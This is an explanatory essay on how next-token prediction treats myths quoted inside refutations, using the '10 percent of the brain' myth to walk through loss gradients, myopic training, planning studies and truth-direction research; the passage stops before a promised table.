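# How next-token prediction trains language models on myths quoted inside refutations

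## What is the worry about training on refutations?

A refutation states a false claim in order to correct it. Fact-checks, encyclopedia entries on popular misconceptions and health agencies' pages about rumours all do this, and developers train language models on web text that includes such pages. A language model learns by predicting each next word of its training text. When the text is a refutation, some of those words are the false claim, so the model practises producing the claim as well as the correction. It is not obvious whether the model learns the myth, the correction or some mixture, and the answer matters to anyone who chooses pages for a training set.

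Take the belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains. It spread through the self-help movement of the 1920s, and people still credit it, wrongly, to Albert Einstein. Brain scans show activity in every area, even during sleep, and damage to almost any area costs a person some ability. A writer who wants to correct the belief has several wordings to choose from:

| Wording | Text | What stands before "10 percent" |
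|---|---|---|
| Myth-first | "People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth. Scans show activity throughout the brain." | "People use only" |
| Fact-first | "Scans show activity throughout the brain. A common myth says that people use only 10 percent." | The true account and the label "a common myth" |
| Negation inside the sentence | "People do not use only 10 percent of their brains." | "People do not use only" |

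The *myth tokens* are the words that state the false claim. The *refuting frame* is the text around them that marks the claim as false, which in the third wording is only "do not". A person who reads any of the three wordings to the end knows that the claim is false, but a language model can use only what is in the last column when it predicts the number.

### How a model learns from a page

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by giving each possible next token a probability. In their example, "all" gets a high probability after "so long and thanks for", while "of" gets a low one. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

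In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a real text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that make up the network, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the model's error (the loss) would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Over trillions of tokens the network learns a great deal about the world, although nobody has labelled the sentences true or false. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers.

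During training, the network processes a whole passage at once, so its input already contains the token it has to predict. The causal mask prevents the prediction from using that token or any later one. *Language Modeling, Transformers*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes a version that gives every later token a score of minus infinity when the network computes how much each token draws on the others, which reduces the later token's influence to zero. In the myth-first text, the model therefore has to predict "10 percent" from "People use only", without using "This is a myth", which comes afterward.

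### Why models repeat common falsehoods

Some wrong answers come from learning the training text badly, as when an early model got a multiplication wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) drew attention to errors that come from learning it well. It defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Because people often write the falsehood, training a model to predict what people write favours the wrong answer.

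Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the first for this kind of error, has 817 questions in 38 categories, all written to draw out misconceptions. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, the largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family, was 17 percent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tasks, so odd phrasing does not explain the original result well. Asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, GPT-J answered about 20 percent, a variation on the myth that people use only 10 percent.

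Those scores are out of date. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reported that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a revised two-choice version. Larger models no longer did worse, even among base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training also helped, since chat models did substantially better than base models of the same general ability. So even when the training objective pushes a model towards a common falsehood, the model won't necessarily repeat it, because other things in the data and in later training push the other way.

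TruthfulQA leaves open what counts as an instance of the falsehood. A debunking page that contains the sentence "People use only 10 percent of their brains" adds to the number of times the sentence occurs, but never offers it as the answer to a question. The two views of training on refutations differ on whether this distinction matters. The page makes the problem worse if what matters is how often the words occur, but may reduce it if what matters is how often people assert them.

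### The argument that the myth gets through

The case for the worry rests only on how the model is trained. In the myth-first text, "10 percent" follows "People use only", so training makes "10 percent" more probable after those words. A few tokens later, "This is a myth" follows the claim, so training makes the denial more probable after the claim. Nothing in the second adjustment is designed to undo the first. The loss is a sum of one term per token, and no term penalises the model for predicting something false. Training on the later sentence does also adjust the computation at the earlier words, but it does so to improve prediction of the later sentence. On this account, the model learns to state the myth and separately learns to deny it once someone has stated it. A user who asks about the brain triggers the first behaviour and may never trigger the second.

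There is good evidence for one part of the worry, that false text in training reaches a model's answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) suggests that next-token prediction may amplify a false association that training text keeps repeating, and compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and then asked about the facts directly. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the injected answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a second test, which used false posts about arson during bushfires, misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that arrests had happened even when the training text kept the count at 24. This is a concern for fact-checkers, who often quote a rumour's wording in full and correct the figure.

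Still, those documents were false and contained no refutation, so they show what happens when a model trains on the claim alone. The argument also depends on a refutation making little difference when it comes after the claim, and the training procedure does not guarantee that. Training on one sentence changes weights that the model uses for every other sentence, so a denial could in principle affect how the model answers a question about the brain, but whether it does would have to be tested.

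### The argument that the correction gets through

The rival view is that a model needs more than a list of frequent sentences to predict web text well. It has to predict that "This is a myth" often follows the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains and seldom follows a sentence about the boiling point of water. It also has to predict that a neuroscience textbook and a self-help advertisement will complete the same opening differently. A model that learns all of this has learned that the 10 percent claim is one that people refute, and it can use that when it answers a question.

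Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) set out a version of this view in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that truthful sources of training text resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, and that a model learns to represent these sources as a group. They contrast this with what they call the classic view, that a model produces the most frequent statement whether or not it is true. To test their proposal, they finetuned Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on true answers to four-fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Finetuning on false answers cut them to 10 percent, and finetuning on ordinary question-and-answer data brought no gain. The questions have no facts in common, so the finetuning could not have supplied the answers to the test questions. Presumably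 the model had learned both the myths and the corrections in pretraining, and the finetuning changed which of them it produced.

I would be cautious about how far that goes.

On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. TruthfulQA's true answers are also often denials. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that used six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, without using the question. It identified the correct answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, and the number of negations contributed most. Some of Alpaca's gain may therefore come from a general habit of saying "no", which is cruder than learning which claims people refute.

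An experiment with invented labels gives the rival view better support. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias was. Each statement carried one of two tags, both random strings. Statements with the first tag agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the second tag contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on tagged statements about new aliases, without any question-and-answer pairs about them. When asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on statements with the first tag, even though its training losses on the two kinds of statement were essentially identical, meaning it had learned to predict both about equally well.

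The same experiment also gives some support to the opposite view. In the first stage, the model absorbed the unreliable statements to some extent too, and scored slightly worse on those aliases than on aliases with no statement. The tag also came before the claim, where the causal mask leaves it visible, so the setup resembles fact-first text more than myth-first text.

### What each view predicts

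To tell the views apart, an experimenter needs a neutral prompt, one that does not signal whether a myth or a fact should follow, such as "How much of their brains do people use?" Suppose one copy of a model trains on a few hundred additional myth-first pages and another copy does not. If the worry is right, the first copy should give "10 percent" a higher probability than the second does. If the rival view is right, the first copy should give "10 percent" the same probability or a lower one, and should give answers such as "nearly all of it" a higher one.

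Other prompts are much less informative. Under both views, "10 percent" should become more probable after "People use only", the opening of the myth-first text, and "This is a myth" should become more probable after the full claim. A researcher who used only the first prompt would conclude that the model had learned the myth, while one who tested the same model with only the second would conclude that it had learned the correction.

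The worry is greatest for myth-first text, because the other two wordings give the model a warning it can use when it predicts the number. But a model that has learned the whole pattern should take much the same lesson from all three wordings.

However, a direct question may not be enough to show whether a model has absorbed a myth. Tian and Rizoiu also had their models make choices in a game that depended on the facts. Training on the false documents made the models choose the injected answer more often than matched truthful training did, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but it changed their direct answers much more. Even when the models passed the direct test on a fact, their decisions still shifted toward the injected answer, and truthful correction restored their direct answers but not their decisions. A model could likewise answer the brain question correctly and still draw on the myth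 when someone asks it to plan a memory course.

### Deleting the pages or keeping them

The two views imply opposite choices for someone assembling a training set. Deleting debunking pages that open with the myth helps if models learn the myth from them. But if models learn the correction, deletion removes the text that marks the claim as false and leaves the advertisements and self-help books that assert it.

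Even if the worry is correct, deleting a refutation from the training data also removes the true account and an example of how to recognise the error. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on data filtered for toxicity are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity. Similarly, a model that had never trained on a refutation might be less likely to repeat a myth unprompted but also less able to correct a user who brings one up. The parallel may not hold, because toxicity is a matter of tone as well as content.

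A middle course is to rewrite the page so that it states each correction and leaves the error implied, as some reference lists of misconceptions already do. Rewriting is worth the effort only if wording changes what the model learns.

How much this matters depends on where else the claim appears. The 10 percent myth has circulated for a century, so adding or removing a few hundred debunking pages probably changes little. When fact-checkers catch a new rumour early, their refutations may be most of the text a model trains on about it, and little other text would offset a wrong choice about those pages.

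## Does the loss reward the myth even when a later sentence refutes it?

The loss does reward the myth, at the myth's own tokens. When a page opens with "People use only 10 percent of their brains", one term in the loss pushes up the probability of "10 percent", and the push is the same size whether the next sentence advertises a memory course or calls the claim a myth. But the refuting sentence also produces a training signal, and part of that signal flows back through the computation the model performed on the myth.

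### The term for "10 percent"

Call the tokens of a text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$. The *autoregressive loss* adds up the model's surprise at each token, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The logarithm is natural. Each term is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Some training programs divide the total by the number of tokens, which changes the scale of the loss but nothing else that matters here.

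Now take two pages with the same opening. An advertisement runs "People use only 10 percent of their brains. Our course unlocks the rest." A fact-check runs "People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth." Counting "10 percent" as a single token for simplicity, its term on both pages is

$$-\log p(\text{10 percent} \mid \text{People use only})$$

This expression includes nothing that comes after the number, so a given model incurs the same loss on the number whether or not a refutation follows. The terms for "of", "their" and "brains" are also the same. The two sums differ only from the next sentence onward, where one has terms for "Our course" and the other for "This is a myth".

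The openings have to be the same. If the fact-check has the headline "Ten myths about the brain", that headline is among the earlier tokens, so the page no longer opens with the myth.

How hard the term pushes depends on the probability that the model already gives to "10 percent". In its last step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

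$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss on it is $-z_t + \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \ \text{ for every other token } k$$

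Training moves against the gradient, so a negative number means a push upward.

| Probability of "10 percent" before the update | Loss on it | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.10 |

When a model gives the myth a probability of 2 percent, the loss pushes that probability up almost as strongly as it can. At 90 percent, the push is about a tenth as strong because there is little left to learn. Raising the logit of "10 percent" by 1, with the others unchanged, would increase its probability from 2 percent to about 5 percent. In real training, logits change only through updates to the weights, and one page among billions changes the weights very little.

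The gradients on the other tokens' logits are positive and add up to 0.98 in the first row of the table. Training therefore lowers the logits of all these tokens, including any that would begin a true sentence, and it lowers those of the likeliest tokens most.

The refuting sentence adds the same kind of terms to the loss. If the model gives "myth" a probability of 0.05 after "People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a", the loss on that token is 3.00 and the gradient on its logit is −0.95. This gradient is also large, but it acts on a different logit at a different position, where the prediction is conditioned on the claim already stated.

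### How the refutation reaches back

The two sentences don't train the model entirely separately, because it predicts "myth" partly from what it computed earlier.

Each layer of a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position. The top layer's hidden state at "only" yields the logits used to predict "10 percent". Later positions can also use the lower layers' states through the attention mechanism. To predict "myth" after "This is a", the model uses states it computed at "only", "10 percent" and "brains". The loss on "myth" depends on those states, so its gradient also passes through the computation that produced them.

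This share is the *later-loss gradient*. The causal mask prevents the word "myth" from influencing the prediction of "10 percent" on the current pass, but the word can still change the weights the model uses the next time it processes "People use only".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out as a double sum. Suppose that the network had a separate copy of its weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. In reality all the copies are the same weights $\theta$, so the full gradient adds up the contributions of every copy:

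$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The expression $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$ is the gradient of the loss at position $j$ with respect to the weights as used at position $i$. Terms with $j < i$ are zero because the causal mask prevents later computation from affecting earlier predictions. The term with $j = i$ trains the model to predict the next token, and terms with $j > i$ make up the later-loss gradient. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) splits the sum the same way and calls the two parts "prediction" and "state".

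For the fact-check, some of the entries are:

| Position | Next token it predicts | Later text whose loss also trains it |
|---|---|---|
| "only" | "10 percent" | "of their brains. This is a myth." |
| The full stop after "brains" | "This" | "is a myth." |
| "a" | "myth" | The final full stop |

For the advertisement, the row for "only" would still have "10 percent" in the middle column, but the right column would have "Our course unlocks the rest" instead of the refutation. The two pages therefore train the computation at "only" differently, even though the loss term for "10 percent" is identical.

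The later loss on "myth" doesn't change the −0.98 in the table. The logits at "only" are used only to predict the next token, "10 percent". Whatever the model predicts, the training program then supplies the real next token from the page, a practice known as teacher forcing. No later prediction uses those logits, so the gradient of the loss on "myth" with respect to the "10 percent" logit at "only" is exactly zero. For the same reason, Monea and colleagues leave out the output layer when they measure how much gradient arrives from later losses.

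The loss on later tokens can change the hidden states that the logits are computed from, so "10 percent" may become more or less probable as a side effect.

### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving useful traces

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways an earlier hidden state can help a later prediction, which bears on how much influence the later-loss gradient has in practice. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for use in later predictions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later, so the model doesn't have to prepare for later tokens.

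The brain example could involve either breadcrumbs or pre-caching. A model that recognises a self-help cliché in "People use only" can use that to predict "10 percent" and, a few words later, "myth", which would be breadcrumbs. If the model also computed at "only" that brain scans contradict the claim, that would be pre-caching, because the result would help it predict later sentences but not "10 percent".

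A model learns to pre-cache only through the gradient from later losses, so Wu and colleagues removed that gradient. In what they call *myopic training*, the model can still use earlier hidden states to make a prediction, but the loss on that prediction does not adjust how the model computed them. The myopia gap is the increase in loss compared with ordinary training, and it measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

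The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation is the only good strategy. At each position, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number and a flag. Usually the right answer is the number itself. One time in ten, the flag indicates that the model must instead multiply each of the previous ten numbers by 10, take the sine of each result and add up the sines. Computing each sine when its number arrives and adding up the stored values later is much easier than computing ten sines at once, even though the sine of the current number is useless for the current answer.

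With ordinary training, the model reached a loss of 0.016. With myopic training the loss was 0.97, not far below the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. The measure is the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does, divided by how often the sum comes up. Linear readouts of the hidden states confirmed that the ordinarily trained model had stored the current number's sine after its first layer.

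One variation matters for refutations because a claim such as the 10 percent myth is only sometimes followed by a denial. When the sum came up one time in a hundred, a given sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed, yet ordinary training still reached 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. The later-loss gradient can therefore train a model to prepare for a later use that is rare, at least when the model is small and has nothing else to learn.

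Ordinary language gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context without preparing for later tokens. In models of this size, then, most of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs.

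Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the prediction of the next one. When the researchers gave a model the earlier hidden states of an ordinary GPT-2 and trained it to predict the next token without preparing for later ones, the loss fell only from 3.28 to 3.26. If that carries over to debunking pages, the training signals from "10 percent" and "myth" seldom conflict, and the model can fit both.

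Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million upward. They describe pre-caching as non-negligible at 2.8 billion. The passages were only 64 tokens long, which is enough to include "This is a myth" in the next sentence but not a correction three paragraphs later.

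### What later work adds

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. They trained very small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Their method blocks somewhat more of the signal than Wu and colleagues' does, because it also stops later losses from training the weights that turn a hidden state into something attention can use. This may explain part of the difference.

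The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary models did, so models do not seem to need pre-caching for simple grammar. But when Rofin and colleagues traced the training of an ordinary model, they found that losses on later tokens helped it learn how far into the story a passage came. Whether someone is about to refute a claim seems closer to that kind of property than to grammar, though this is a guess by analogy.

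Rofin and colleagues also describe a route, which they call circuit sharing, that Wu and colleagues did not analyse. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it does not help. For example, recognising the 10 percent claim as disputed is immediately useful at the end of the sentence, when the next word may be "This". Once the model has learned to recognise it there, it may also do so at other positions.

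Both routes appear in a model that Rofin and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board have no bearing on which moves are legal next, and the loss on the next move contributed nothing detectable to the model's representation of them. The model still learned to represent these squares through later losses and shared weights, although less reliably than squares that affected the next move. By analogy, a language model could come to represent "this claim gets refuted" at a point where doing so doesn't help it predict the next token.

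The evidence again favours breadcrumbs for ordinary prose in a larger model. In Gemma 2, an open Google model, Rofin and colleagues compared how much each internal feature affected the next token with how much it affected all later tokens. Features with unusually large or small later effects tended to concern code and other formal text. The features with larger later effects also contributed less to predicting specific words up to five tokens further ahead.

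If a hidden state's two jobs, predicting the next token and storing information for later ones, compete, separating them should help. Monea and colleagues built a transformer that adds an extra position after every token to make the prediction, so the original position is free to store information. This lowered the loss at every size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. However, much of that gain came from the extra computation. A control model with the same extra step but no separation had a loss only about 0.02 higher than the full design at each size. So the two jobs do compete, but only slightly in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

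### Do larger models look ahead to the refutation?

If a model looked further ahead, its hidden state at "only" might already indicate that a denial was coming. The word "myth" appears about ten tokens after "People use only". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how well a linear readout of a model's hidden states could identify upcoming words in general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better in any of the three models than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a similar decline when models reason step by step, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge. These tests look for exact words, though, and a hidden state could indicate that a correction is coming without specifying its wording.

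Models do compute further ahead when a task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's computation before a prediction usually covered only the next few tokens, but that models trained to find paths through a network also encoded later steps. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found across many models that altering a model's earlier hidden states could change the rhyme or short answer it later produced.

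*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test. It counts a model as planning only if the model has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans for "accountant" should write "an", not "a". In the Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the model less likely to write "an", so its representation of the coming word did influence the word before it.

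The same models prepared much less for words further ahead. In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often make the two largest models they steered end on a different rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. They contrast this with earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as its rhyme in advance and wrote a line to fit. They consider teacher forcing as one possible explanation. If a model in training fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the program supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model's next prediction still starts from the correct text.

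Qwen-3 14B is small by current standards, and planning improved with size in these experiments, so the largest models of 2026 may well plan further ahead. But planning ahead might not make them avoid the myth. On a myth-first page, a model might plan its text around the denial "This is a myth", as Haiku planned a line around "rabbit". It would still state the myth first, because the denial refers back to it.

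### What the later loss can change

The gradient from the loss on later tokens can train a model to represent the 10 percent claim, as it processes it, as one that is about to be refuted. This lowers the loss on "This is a myth", and it may help more widely. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that representing whether a claim is true can lower the loss on later tokens. The best place for such a representation is the end of the claim, where the whole sentence is available, but by then the model has already predicted "10 percent".

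The probability that training aims to give "10 percent" after "People use only" depends on how often the number follows those words. A refutation that states the myth first adds one more occurrence, and the loss on the later refuting sentence does not directly lower the target. That sentence can affect the prediction only through the hidden states and weights that the two sentences share, and the mathematics does not determine whether it raises or lowers the probability.

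Teaching a model what to say later can indirectly change what it does earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment that trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although the training had not directly targeted that behaviour. Removing the representations that the training had added largely undid the improvement.

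That is the best reason to doubt that a model simply learns to state the myth and, separately, to deny it. But the experiment's training did not also reward the behaviour that the reflections were meant to discourage, whereas a myth-first page trains the model on both "10 percent" and "This is a myth" in the same update. An experimenter could separate these two signals. Myopic training would keep the push towards "10 percent" but remove the refutation's influence on the earlier hidden states. Loss masking would drop the myth tokens' own terms from the loss, removing that push but keeping the refutation's influence.

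## What would a model learn if it fitted the text perfectly?

If a model had so much capacity and training that no change to its weights could lower the loss further, it would reproduce the frequencies of its training text in every context. For the 10 percent myth, those frequencies would determine what the model predicts after the myth's opening words and after the full claim, but not how it answers a question.

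### What the lowest loss requires

Take every place in the training text where the same words $x$ have just occurred. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of those places where token $y$ comes next, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss at those places is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy, $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the text is after those words, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, measures the mismatch between the frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every token a probability equal to its frequency.

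Suppose 100 training texts begin "People use only" and all continue "10 percent of their brains." Thirty then endorse the claim and 70 refute it.

| Words so far | What follows in the 100 texts | Prediction of a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| "People use only" | "10 percent" in all 100 | "10 percent": 1 |
| "People use only 10 percent of their brains." | A refutation in 70, an endorsement in 30 | Refutation: 0.7; endorsement: 0.3 |
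| "How much of their brains do people use?" | Nothing, because no text contains the question | Anything |

In the first row, a perfect fit would give "10 percent" a probability of 1 whether all 100 texts refuted the claim or none did. A model that cut this probability to one half would add 0.69 to its loss on every text, including the refutations. Only texts that continue the opening differently can lower the probability a perfect fit would give. Adding 25 pages that begin "People use only the muscles they need" would lower it to 0.8.

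What the refutations change is the second row. If a program samples text from this model after "People use only", it will write the myth every time and refute it 70 percent of the time. (A program that always took the likelier continuation would always refute it.)

The model learns the 70–30 split even if it is an accident of which pages a crawler collected. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, measured how much learning such accidents lowers the loss, using an invented language where they could compute every term of the loss. Some of its sentences chained two facts, as in "the birthplace of the mother of a". A model that matched the training frequencies would have a loss 2.03 lower per chained sentence than a predictor that encoded the facts but treated all entities alike.

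### Why the question stays open

The loss doesn't measure how a model would answer a question that never occurs in the training texts. Two models that fit the 100 texts perfectly would have the same loss on them even if one answered "10 percent" and the other "nearly all of it". Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept the first two rows of the table. They disagree about how learning carries over from those contexts to the third.

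Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained a transformer on it, then gave the model openings that break the order, such as "abaa". The model still balanced the a's and b's in 43.7 percent of cases, although the loss did not require it to. Two other models, which the researchers had pushed towards or away from this behaviour, reached the same minimal loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

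Real training sets contain questions about the brain, so the third row is rarely completely empty. But a rare question has little effect on the average loss. If it appears in one text in a million, giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99 raises the model's average loss by less than 0.000005 per text. Reizinger and colleagues make the same point formally for prompts that are possible but very unlikely.

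Loss is also an imprecise guide to what larger models have learned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested successive saved versions of OLMo3, an open model family. The prompts gave correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked the model to judge a surprising truth or a common misconception. The models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and by what sounds true, while the pretraining loss looked stable. On a separate arithmetic test with a misleading pattern in the examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81 percent to zero and returned to 81.7 percent within about 40 billion tokens of training.

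A fact learned in one form may not carry over to another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, finetuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, a model could recite the text yet fail the questions. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7 percent accuracy in that case, compared with over 96.6 percent when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. The models trained on varied texts associated the facts with the person's name, whereas without that variety the information was spread over the other words of the biography and questions did not retrieve it.

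Varied wording could favour either the truth or the myth. Fact-checkers often quote a rumour in the same words and explain the truth in different ways, which should make the truth easier to reach from a question. If believers keep rephrasing the rumour, it should become easier to reach too. Question-and-answer pages also make facts easier to reach. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person.

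Current models still transfer facts unevenly between formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using six formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments. In 47.9 percent of testable cases, the model had learned a fact in one format but did not show it in another by the expected point in training, even though it could already handle that second format. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 percent.

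Facts that a model could produce, for instance by filling in a blank, generally carried over to formats that ask it to choose or judge, but not the other way round. Predicting "This is a myth" after a claim is closer to judging a statement than to producing an answer. If the comparison holds, the refutation in myth-first text may train the skill that transfers less well.

### Why it pays to learn the frame

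A model can lower its loss by learning which claims people refute. Suppose we add 100 more texts that open with a true statement about the brain, which nobody refutes. A model that didn't distinguish between the two kinds of opening would assign a probability of 0.35 to a refutation after either one. Its average loss on whether a refutation follows would be 0.65. A model that distinguished between them would reduce this loss to 0.31.

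The model could do so just by memorising that this sentence tends to be refuted. A more general sense of which statements are false would be more useful, because it would also help with claims whose refutations the model has not memorised.

Joshi and colleagues tested when such a general signal forms. They trained small transformers on equations by invented writers. For each operator, a writer used either the right or the wrong meaning most of the time. When some writers were reliable on every operator, a simple classifier could predict from the model's hidden states whether its next answer would be true. This was harder when each writer was reliable on different operators, so the signal depended on reliable writers resembling one another.

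Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a model can learn to separate true from false even when sources don't differ in style. According to their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, true statements in ordinary text tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. If a page has just said that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can better predict that the page will go on to say the Earth is flat.

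They built this pattern into artificial training data. Each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program draws both at random. Nothing labels an example as true or false, but a model that works out whether the first attribute is correct knows how far to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this lowers its loss on the second one by

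$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The gain is 0.69 when half of the examples are true and 0.056 when 99 percent are.

### How one layer tells true from false

In the simplest version, the model has a single layer that averages contributions from the tokens so far. Let $e_x$ be the input vector for subject $x$, $u_y$ the direction that raises the logit of attribute $y$, $y^*$ the correct attribute for $x$, and $x^*$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. After training, the first subject and attribute together contribute a multiple of

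$$\left(\beta_1 u_{y^*} - \beta_2 u_y\right) + \left(\alpha_2 e_{x^*} - \alpha_1 e_x\right)$$

where the four coefficients are positive. The subject adds a prediction of its correct attribute, and the attribute that actually appears subtracts itself. If the statement is true, then $y = y^*$ and $x = x^*$, so the terms in each bracket cancel, at least partly. If it is false they do not cancel, and the squared length of the vector is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

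The model then normalises each hidden state, a standard step that rescales it to a fixed length. The leftover terms are small after a true statement, so rescaling enlarges the model's prediction for the second attribute and makes it confident. After a false statement, these terms take up part of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker.

Normalisation also turns the difference in length into a difference in position. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a flat boundary separates true from false statements at the first attribute after normalisation, but not before. Researchers call the direction across such a boundary a *truth direction*.

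When all the weights could change, the model learned in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99 percent true examples, it memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, and gave them a probability near 1 even in false examples. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and did so quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false statement. A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, and with no false examples it never happened. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same phases in transformers of two to nine layers trained on simple English assertions, one type of fact at a time.

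### Do pretrained models do the same?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for both effects in Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta trained on ordinary text. A linear classifier separated true from false statements about which language a person speaks with over 95 percent accuracy in the middle and last layers. Putting two false statements, rather than two true ones, before a new statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Moving the hidden states along the truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even after false statements, so the model uses something like this direction.

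They also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. In the table, a classifier score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones.

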